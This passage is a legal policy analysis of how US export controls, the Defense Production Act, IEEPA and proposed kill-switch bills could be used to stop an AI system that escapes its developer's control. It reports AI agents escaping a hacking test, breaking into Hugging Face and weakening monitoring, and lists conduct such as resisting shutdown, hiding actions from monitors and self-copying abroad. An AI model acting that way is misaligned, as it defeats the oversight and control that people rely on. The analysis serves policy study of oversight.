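Foreign customers can also respond by buying elsewhere. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch and other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with communications satellites and encryption. He thinks overly loose controls are just as bad, and doubts that any technical fix to a model's safeguards will be permanent. A foreign bank that lost Fable overnight might sensibly keep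 a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, since the US government could not switch that model off by sending a letter.

### Three hard cases

The June order worked because Fable had foreign users and Anthropic couldn't separate them from its American users. Those conditions may not hold for a lab that has lost control of a system.

When only a lab's staff can use a model, the law supports a licence requirement, at least for staff who handle the weights; even the Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. But the requirement would lock out only the foreign staff, and their American colleagues could go on training, testing and running the model. OpenAI could have received such a letter before its July test and still have run the test, provided that US persons did the work.

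The letter might make an emergency worse, because a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein warned. Lutnick seems to have recognised this, because he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement two weeks after imposing it, but a lab couldn't wait that long for its engineers in an emergency.

If all of a lab's staff are US citizens, permanent residents or protected individuals, none of them can receive a deemed export. BIS could still cut off the lab's foreign customers, but if the lab had none, Lutnick's letter would not affect how it trained or ran its models. The letter also required a licence for an "in-country transfer", but in the regulations that phrase means a change of user or use within a foreign country, not a transfer between two Americans. Even a lab with foreign customers could avoid a full shutdown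 next time by checking customers' passports in advance and continuing to serve Americans.

The last case is a copy of the model already running abroad. American export rules can still apply to an item once it is overseas, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines sending it from one foreign country to another as a "reexport", which may also need a licence. A letter could therefore stop a law-abiding foreign company, though not a thief, from passing the copy on. It wouldn't make the company switch the copy off, because running a model on the same machine doesn't send it anywhere. If the system had copied itself onto a machine abroad, the lab might be guilty of an unlicensed export, but penalising the lab wouldn't stop the copy.

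A licence requirement would therefore not shut down the system in any of these cases. At most, it would cut off some staff and customers from it. To stop a system that is still on the lab's own servers, officials would need the power to order the lab to act, whatever the nationality of its staff.

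## Compelled production and economic emergency powers

Two older statutes let the president give American companies orders without going back to Congress each time. The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, covers what companies make and whom they serve first. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), from 1977, covers dealings that involve a foreign country or national. The DPA avoids the main weakness of the export order against Anthropic, because it applies whatever the nationality of a lab's staff and customers. But Congress wrote it to get things made, so it is less suited to stopping a runaway system.

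### Which parts of the DPA are in force

Most of the DPA's provisions are temporary. Those provisions lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and the U.S. Congress most recently extended them from 30 September to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September. On 3 December, Senate leaders were preparing a year-end package to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The package would be an obvious place for another extension, but its terms were still unsettled.

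Parts of the Defense Production Act would survive a lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place new orders under existing ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that a few sections never expire, including section 707, which protects companies that obey an order, and section 708, on voluntary agreements. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the information powers in section 705 last two years longer than the act's other expiring sections.

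A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 but allow compulsory priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by August it had no Senate companion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The new condition would hardly slow a president down if an AI system escaped control, because declaring a national emergency takes only a signature. It would do more to restrain routine use of the act. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises that use, arguing that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention.

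### Priority orders and allocation

Section 101 contains two powers. The first, the priority power, lets the president require a company to accept and perform contracts that he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of its other work, if he finds it capable of performing them. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these "rated orders" a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. The power excludes employment contracts, so officials could not use it to conscript a lab's engineers.

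Commerce Department rules normally give a company ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject a rated order, but in an emergency the time can be as short as six hours. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab. Section 706 matters more, because under it a court must order compliance once the government shows that a company has broken the act or is about to.

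The other power, allocation, lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in any manner and on any conditions he considers necessary for national defence. He doesn't need a contract to do this. But before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

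The act's definition of "national defense" is broad enough to cover a loss of control over an AI system. It includes protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and the president doesn't have to show that an enemy caused the danger.

### Information demands and the reporting duty of 2024

Section 705 lets the president demand information, records and sworn testimony from any company, and inspect its "premises or property", when this is necessary to administer the act. Officials must first define the purpose and scope of the inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, officials have to ask a federal court to enforce it.

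Biden used this section in his October 2023 order on AI. It required Commerce to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above any model then known, and from owners of very large computing clusters. By the end of January 2024 the administration had begun requiring developers to submit reports that included their safety test results. BIS proposed a rule that September to make the reports quarterly, but never finished it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

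Critics objected that Congress wrote section 705 to support production programmes, and that Biden was using it to supervise safety. No court ruled on the objection. The administration's best answer relied on a 2003 amendment that lets the president gather information for studies of how well American industry can support national defence. That covers questions about who owns how many chips. It covers safety tests less obviously, though the Pentagon can hardly judge how useful an AI model is without knowing how often it behaves in unintended ways.

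Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has not changed since 2024, so Trump could revive the quarterly reporting duty. A quarterly report would not have helped much last July, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face within days. A targeted demand for a lab's logs would be more useful, provided officials had already heard about the incident. But section 705 would let them only inspect a lab's servers, not operate them.

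### Voluntary agreements

Section 708 lets competitors make agreements to cooperate under government sponsorship and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to coordinate makers and distributors of medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. AI labs and cloud providers could use it to plan how they would warn each other about an escaped system, search for copies and lend each other engineers. Section 708 also offers a defence against claims for breach of contract when a company acts under such an agreement in an emergency, which might matter a great deal to a cloud provider deciding whether to cut off its largest customer.

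The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump made a finding in these words in a memorandum to Hegseth on 11 June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. That finding concerned munitions and supply chains, so officials would probably want a separate one for AI.

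An agreement among labs to stop training would be harder to justify, because section 708 is meant for preparedness programmes and for expanding supply. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The process takes months, so an agreement would help in an emergency only if the companies had signed it beforehand.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Bloomberg Law reported in *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) that officials said the Act would let them use the company's software even if it didn't agree to their terms. Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that whether the law allowed this depended on what the government was demanding.

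If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the two usage bans that Anthropic had refused to drop, the government could argue that this was the same product. Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept a contract he thinks necessary, and the government could argue that this power extends to the contract's terms.

Anthropic would have had two good replies. Commerce's rules allow a supplier to reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. And section 707 forbids a supplier to give priority orders worse terms than comparable orders, which suggests that the usual terms are sufficient. On this reading, the act gives the government's orders priority but doesn't let it rewrite the terms. But Anthropic had already waived most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, so the government could dispute what its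 regular terms were.

The Pentagon's case was weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The government could reply that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. But a court might well apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive can claim a power of great economic or political importance.

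Joel Dodge, a specialist in the Defense Production Act at Vanderbilt University, said in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that officials had never used the act to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The lack of precedent counts only slightly against the Pentagon, because makers of shells and trucks don't normally restrict how the army uses their products, so the issue would rarely have come up.

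The Center for American Progress pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because he was calling Claude both a risk to exclude and a product the military couldn't do without. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by the Friday deadline. The administration chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no judge had to decide whether the government can use the DPA to change a product's terms.

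### Using a production law to stop production

Hegseth wanted more from Anthropic, but an official dealing with a loss of control would have to use section 101 to restrict a company's activity. The most direct way is to allocate computing power away from a training run or a running model.

The Defense Production Act has been used to ban production as well as compel it. In October 1950 the National Production Authority, which ran the controls during the Korean War, forbade builders to start work on bowling alleys and other places of amusement. In November 1951 it banned the manufacture of colour television sets. The Commerce Department's current rules still provide for allocation directives that make a company stop producing an item or divert its facilities to another purpose, but the power to halt production has seen little recent use. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency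 used the allocation power to reserve scarce protective equipment, such as masks, for use inside the United States, but that rule limited exports rather than production.

The president can also allocate computing power, because chips are materials, rented computing is a service and a data centre is a facility. Officials could therefore send a directive to the cloud provider instead of the lab. Section 707 would protect the provider from a damages claim by the lab, even if a court later found the directive invalid.

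The weakness in this argument is that the computing power might not go to any defence use. The ban on colour television was meant to save materials and engineers for defence work. Congress's findings, at the start of the act in the U.S. Code, describe "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes". Idle chips don't serve a defence purpose in any ordinary sense. Officials could find a use for them, such as searching for software flaws that an escaped system might exploit, but a judge would ask why the government needed those particular chips at that moment when it could have rented others.

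A president who used allocation to ban all training runs above a certain size would probably lose in court, because there would be no shortage to manage and the ban would amount to a licensing regime that Congress hasn't passed. A directive lasting a few days against one system that was attacking hospitals would have a much better chance of surviving. The machines running the system would be the source of the damage, protecting infrastructure is part of the act's definition of national defence, and few judges would want to order a cloud provider to switch the system back on.

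Such a directive would have to cover running models as well as training them, or the lab's finished models would stay in operation. It would also have to cover more than one provider's chips, or the lab could load its saved weights onto another provider's machines and continue there.

Officials could also use a priority contract to buy safety work, such as requiring a lab to isolate a system, preserve the logs and test its containment before doing any more commercial work. This fits the act better, because the government would be ordering a service. But a company may normally refuse an order for a service it doesn't perform, or one it has provided only for itself over the past two years. A lab that contains only its own models could therefore normally refuse. Commerce might be able to override the refusal, but it would have to define a service that labs don't currently sell.

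A rated order also displaces other work only as far as needed to fill it, so a lab with enough staff and chips could do the safety work and continue the training run that had worried officials. And an unwilling lab could fulfil the contract badly, because nobody has a specification for a safe frontier model that a government inspector could use to check what the lab delivers.

The contract would be most useful to a lab that wants to stop but fears being sued by its customers. If a bank had paid for uninterrupted service, the lab could tell it that a federal order took priority, and section 707 of the Defense Production Act would protect the lab from liability.

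### IEEPA and the foreign element

IEEPA is the statute behind most American sanctions. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that has its source wholly or substantially outside the United States. He may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to one year under the DPA.

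The foreign interest in property is fairly easy to find. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois, while it investigated the charity's possible links to terrorism. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that an American corporation's property could fall under IEEPA if foreigners had a beneficial interest in it. Leading labs have foreign investors and customers. A minority shareholding is a weaker link than a charity's promise to spend its money abroad, but the government could still argue that it gives foreigners an interest in the lab's property.

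The main obstacle is the requirement that the threat come from abroad. If an American lab's system escapes from an American data centre because American engineers made a mistake, the threat is domestic and does not meet that requirement.

IEEPA also exempts imports and exports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 Trump tried to use the act to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and two federal judges blocked the restrictions because they would have cut off users' videos and messages. An order that stopped foreigners from reading a chatbot's answers might fail for the same reason. The exemption would help a lab much less if its agent were sending commands to break into a bank, because those commands could hardly be called a publication.

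In May 2019 Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' information and communications technology in American networks. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit a transaction in such technology if a company under an adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, made or supplied it, and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce relied on the order in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's sales.

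The order would let Commerce keep a Chinese lab's AI service out of the American market. It would not normally cover a model built by OpenAI or Anthropic, because no adversary controls either company. Commerce usually lets the companies involved respond before it makes a final decision, so a case can take months.

### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth's ultimatum, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world, relying on IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that none of the powers listed in IEEPA is a power to raise revenue.

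Three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. The other three, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

The ruling does little to weaken IEEPA as a way of cutting off business with foreigners. Congress explicitly listed the powers to block and prohibit transactions, and the case was about a power it hadn't listed. A president could still forbid American companies to do business with a foreign server operator.

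The Supreme Court's ruling is a much bigger problem for anyone who hopes to base domestic AI regulation on the general language of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A government lawyer might argue that every frontier lab has some foreign shareholder, and that the president may therefore "regulate" how it uses its computers. That would turn a sanctions law into a licensing law for American research, and six justices have declined to find such a broad power in the same word. The Defense Production Act is a different statute, but a lab fighting a broad allocation order under it would certainly quote Chief Justice Roberts on emergencies.

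### A system at home and a system abroad

Suppose a lab in California loses control of a system that runs entirely on rented servers in Virginia and is breaking into American companies. IEEPA would be close to useless. The president could say that a foreign government might steal the system, but that is a different threat from the break-ins.

Under the DPA, officials could send the cloud provider an allocation directive and ask a court to enforce it if the provider refused. This is probably the best use of the act in a loss of control, because the provider can cut the power even when the lab's engineers have failed to regain control. The directive would still rest on the doubtful claim that leaving machines idle serves national defence. A provider that trusted the officials and knew about section 707 might well obey first and dispute that claim later.

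The Defense Production Act applies to the United States and its territories, which limits its use if an AI system has copied itself onto servers abroad. A directive might still work on an American provider with a data centre in Ireland, because the provider's managers are in the United States, though the provider could challenge it. The act gives the president no authority over an Irish company's servers.

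IEEPA fits this case better, since at least part of the threat now comes from outside the country. The president might not need to declare a new emergency, because Barack Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity from abroad in 2015 and his successors have renewed it. The Treasury could freeze a hosting company's American assets and forbid Americans to send it payments, software or equipment. It could not put the AI system on the sanctions list, because the list is for people and organisations.

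Sanctions make it harder for a hosting company to do business, but they do not take its servers offline. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had supplied the ransomware gang LockBit. The next day Dutch police announced that they had gone to a data centre in Amsterdam and taken 127 of the company's servers offline.

Zservers knew what kind of customers it had, but an AI system looking for somewhere to run might choose a poorly secured server at a Polish university without the university's knowledge. Sanctioning the university would punish a victim, and a phone call to its system administrator would probably be enough to get the server switched off.

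## Emergency shutdown orders: what other industries have and what Congress has proposed

Congress wrote the laws on exports, procurement and defence production for other purposes, so officials have to interpret them broadly to stop a running AI system. In a few older industries, Congress has directly given an agency the power to issue emergency shutdown orders. Such an order requires a company to stop an activity immediately, and any hearing is held afterwards.

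A statute that authorizes emergency shutdown orders has to specify what triggers an order, which official decides, how quickly the company must obey, when the order expires and who can review it. In American law, the rules on these points differ for aircraft, pipelines, the electricity grid and nuclear reactors.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after that, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it saw no basis for doing so. On 13 March the FAA banned the model from American airspace and told American airlines to stop flying it anywhere, because satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

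Under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), the FAA's administrator can issue emergency orders without advance notice. The administrator only has to be "of the opinion" that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action, and doesn't need to know the cause. The FAA must begin a formal proceeding immediately, and an airline has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review. The statute sets no expiry date for these orders. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, until the FAA had approved Boeing's changes to the flight-control software.

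The FAA already certified every American airline and kept a register of aircraft, so it knew whom to order and could easily see whether they obeyed. No federal agency is known to keep a comparable list of frontier models and the data centres that run them.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down its own pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, because it feared the attack would spread to the pipeline's control equipment.

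Three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipelines as well as airports, issued a directive requiring the main pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, keep a security coordinator on call at all times and review their weaknesses within 30 days. In July a second directive required specific protections and a recovery plan. The TSA can issue such directives without notice when it decides that transport security requires them immediately. They lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies them. The board ratified both of these directives.

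Both directives required companies to prepare, and neither ordered a pipeline shut down. For AI, requiring preparation may be more useful than a power to order a shutdown, because such an order achieves little if the lab has never built a way to stop its system. But rules written in a hurry can get the details wrong. Pipeline companies complained that the second directive was too prescriptive, and a year later the TSA rewrote it to specify results instead of methods.

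### The grid and nuclear reactors

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the energy secretary give grid companies orders without notice or a hearing, but only after the president declares a "grid security emergency" in writing. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can reissue it only if the president makes a new declaration.

The trigger includes "imminent danger", so officials don't have to wait for a blackout. But an electronic attack must be a "malicious act", a phrase that fits a hacker better than an AI system with no human attacker behind it. The order must also protect or restore the grid, so the secretary might be able to have a utility disconnect a data centre if a runaway system there were attacking power stations, but not if it were attacking banks. Large data centres also have backup generators, so the system might keep running for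 hours or even days after the mains supply was cut.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act on a danger before an accident happens. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident, but neither of the plant's reactors ran again until 1989. Under the commission's rules, an order can take effect immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if the operator broke the rules wilfully. The operator can demand a hearing and argue that the order rests on mere suspicion.

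The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can easily order a reactor to shut down because a reactor needs a licence, which the commission can suspend. An AI lab needs no licence to train or run a model, so Congress would have to create a separate shutdown power or introduce licensing first.

### Why CISA cannot order a lab to stop

CISA issues emergency directives, but only to other parts of the government. In December 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' Orion, a program for managing computer networks. On 13 December CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. This instruction was only advice for the thousands of private organisations that had installed the same update.

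Under 44 U.S.C. 3553(h), the Secretary of Homeland Security may direct the head of an agency to protect that agency's information systems, including those a contractor runs on its behalf. The law covers how the government manages its own computers, and it exempts the systems of the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. If a lab lost control of a model, CISA could therefore make the Treasury disconnect from the model within hours, but it couldn't make the lab shut the model down.

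### Section 706 and the threat of war

Bullock and colleagues cite the emergency power in section 706 of the Communications Act by its number in the U.S. Code, 606(c). Their generous reading, that it covers the computers in a data centre, is very hard to defend. Besides radio stations, subsection (c) covers only devices that are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and servers are not used for navigation. Congress added this language in 1951 to stop enemy bombers from steering by American transmitters.

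Subsection (d) is more promising because it lets the president close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control. That could include the cables and switches that connect a data centre to the internet. Cutting that connection would prevent an AI system in the data centre from attacking anyone else's computers, even if it was still running.

But the president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States", and an accident at a lab in San Francisco doesn't meet that condition. In the first hours of an attack, officials might not know whether a foreign government was responsible, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess a proclamation based on that uncertainty. Once officials traced the attack to an American lab, they would lose that justification. Proclaiming a threat of war over a software accident could also alarm a foreign government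 that had nothing to do with it.

In 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a narrower emergency power over the networks that run critical infrastructure. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch", and the full Senate never voted on the bill. The sponsors of the main AI shutdown bill have adopted the label themselves.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give CISA 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could then in an emergency order a company to do any of these things.

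The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others over a network and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out every new model. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. A court would probably treat a company's successive models as one technology, and CISA would have to update the definitions regularly, but fixing the wording now would be safer.

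An emergency order requires a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
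- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting its monitoring and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only unintended conduct has to cause harm before it counts. The loss-of-control category is broad enough to include a coding assistant that switches off a safety check to finish a job faster. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring would probably qualify too, if they ran on a model that OpenAI sells. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident, so it could be as mild as suspending one account.

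The secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding that an incident has occurred. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, by on-site inspection if necessary. Requiring companies to preserve the weights is sensible, because a frightened company might otherwise delete the model investigators need to study.

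The bill sets no deadline for obeying an order, but the company must confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The order also has no expiry date, unlike an order to protect the grid, which lapses after 15 days. The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary for reconsideration, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

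Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. CISA must offer a hearing before it imposes a fine, so a fine would not stop a system immediately. To do that, the attorney general would have to ask a district court for an injunction.

### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face breach

Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June export order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill's text doesn't clearly cover either. Lieu's published copy has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain the poor fit.

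Under the bill, a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, so whether the break-in meets this condition depends on whether the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The government could argue that it did, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and that the agents were still trying to solve the test. The company said that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

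The government's reading is more sensible, since a virus that had escaped a laboratory and infected people nearby would not be described as still under test. But a company facing fines of $20 million a day would challenge that reading in court.

The word "goal" is also a problem, because OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the test and they pursued that goal by means it hadn't intended. The government could argue that breaking into Hugging Face was itself an unintended goal, or that the agents had disobeyed instructions in a "high-stakes context". Either argument might succeed, but a definition of loss of control should not depend on whether a break-in counts as a goal or a means.

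An order could still have been useful after the breach. OpenAI was slow to find every running version of the prototype's family of models, and CISA's inspectors could have checked whether it had found them all. The bill's reporting rule would have helped less, because it gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and OpenAI went public about a day after it worked out what had happened.

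### An unreleased model and a danger found in time

One of the models in the breach was an unreleased prototype. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems companies offer to third parties. A lab that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would therefore have a good argument that the bill didn't apply to that model, however much it earned from older ones. CISA might extend the definitions by rule, since the bill directs it to consider companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. But a court might doubt that a power to "update" a definition includes dropping one of its main conditions.

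The bill also does little about a danger that has not yet become an incident. Suppose a lab's tests show that a model on sale to the public will try to copy itself to outside servers whenever it can. The secretary couldn't order anything, because nothing has happened outside a test. The rules could require the lab to be able to respond to a "credible risk", but the lab would decide whether to respond. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was able to order Peach Bottom to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty, before they had caused an accident.

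The June dispute over Fable 5 would probably have failed the same test. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by probing the model, and there was no public evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. Some incidents the bill covers would give early warning, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, which can happen before anyone is hurt. But labs look for that behaviour mainly in tests, which the bill excludes.

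Exempting only tests with no outside effects would settle the testing question for the Hugging Face breach, but not for a danger found in a contained test. To cover such a danger, Congress would have to allow an order whenever a test reveals an imminent danger to the public.

### Objections and prospects

The most common objection is that a shutdown power would slow innovation. Lieu replied on CNBC that the bill doesn't affect how companies build their models, only whether someone can stop a finished model with a dangerous flaw (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That is a fair answer to the objection, but it also implies that the bill would do little during training. Lieu also said in the interview that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models.

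Definitions are a more serious problem. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticises a proposal by OpenAI and points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. That point applies here too. The Kill Switch Act avoids measurement by listing behaviours, some of which investigators could confirm from logs, though a system's "intention" would be harder to establish that way.

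The bill might also make labs less candid with CISA. Companies share information with the agency partly because it has little power to punish them, and the bill would let it shut down a lab's main product. A shutdown could itself do damage if hospitals or utilities relied on the model. The bill directs CISA to consider that risk, and suggests moving dependent services to a backup or an older version of the model.

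Supporters include several AI-safety groups, which mainly argue that no existing law guarantees that a lab can switch off its own system. Moran had introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

By late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it does lapse, he will be well placed to reintroduce it, because he will then join the leadership of the new Democratic majority. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own kill-switch bill, but senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Roll Call's *AI threats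 confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

### The Great American AI Act and its successor

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, lists no section on emergency orders in its table of contents, but it would require developers to report dangerous incidents. They would have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, to CAISI. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

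Large developers would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by CAISI. The verifiers would examine each developer twice a year and would have to refer to the attorney general any violation involving imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, for three years the draft would override state laws on developing AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, opposed the draft within hours.

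Obernolte and Trahan added a shutdown power to the successor bill they introduced on 23 July, the same day as Lieu's. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act against an unreleased model and before an incident has occurred. An independent verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

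The threshold is much higher than in Lieu's bill. The secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no harm on that scale. A secretary could argue that hacking agents loose on the internet might have caused that much harm, but would need more evidence than anyone had in the first few days. OpenAI would still have had to report the loss of control, because the reporting rule has no such threshold.

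The FRONTIER Act would set more careful time limits. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, without prior notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it, and would last at most 45 days. The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days and get a decision within another 30. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose its main product for over a month before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry up to 10 years in prison.

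An order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted in concert with the developer. A cloud provider that received the order and kept renting servers to the lab for the forbidden work would risk the same penalties. But the secretary could only suspend or restrict the lab's work. Section 8 doesn't mention requiring a lab to preserve its logs or search for escaped copies of its model, and Lieu's bill requires it to preserve the logs but not to search.

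Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer improvise with export controls or the Defense Production Act on those grounds, but they could still try to give a different reason. In his June letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence and never mentioned catastrophe. A similar letter might hold up in court unless the court found that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

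The FRONTIER Act has gone to two House committees and might still change. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wants to add rules on containing models during testing. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no new bill text by the end of the month.

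## Warrants and government operations inside private computers

A shutdown order relies on the company to carry it out. If the company can't, or if its system has spread to other people's computers, government staff may have to access the affected computers and shut the system down themselves. They normally need the owner's consent or a judge's warrant for this. The FBI has several times used warrants to delete malware from private computers whose owners didn't know it was there.

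### Who leads the response

Barack Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, divides up the federal response to cyber incidents. It puts the FBI in charge of investigating a serious incident and disrupting whoever is behind it. The Department of Homeland Security's job of helping victims protect and repair their systems now belongs to CISA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence support.

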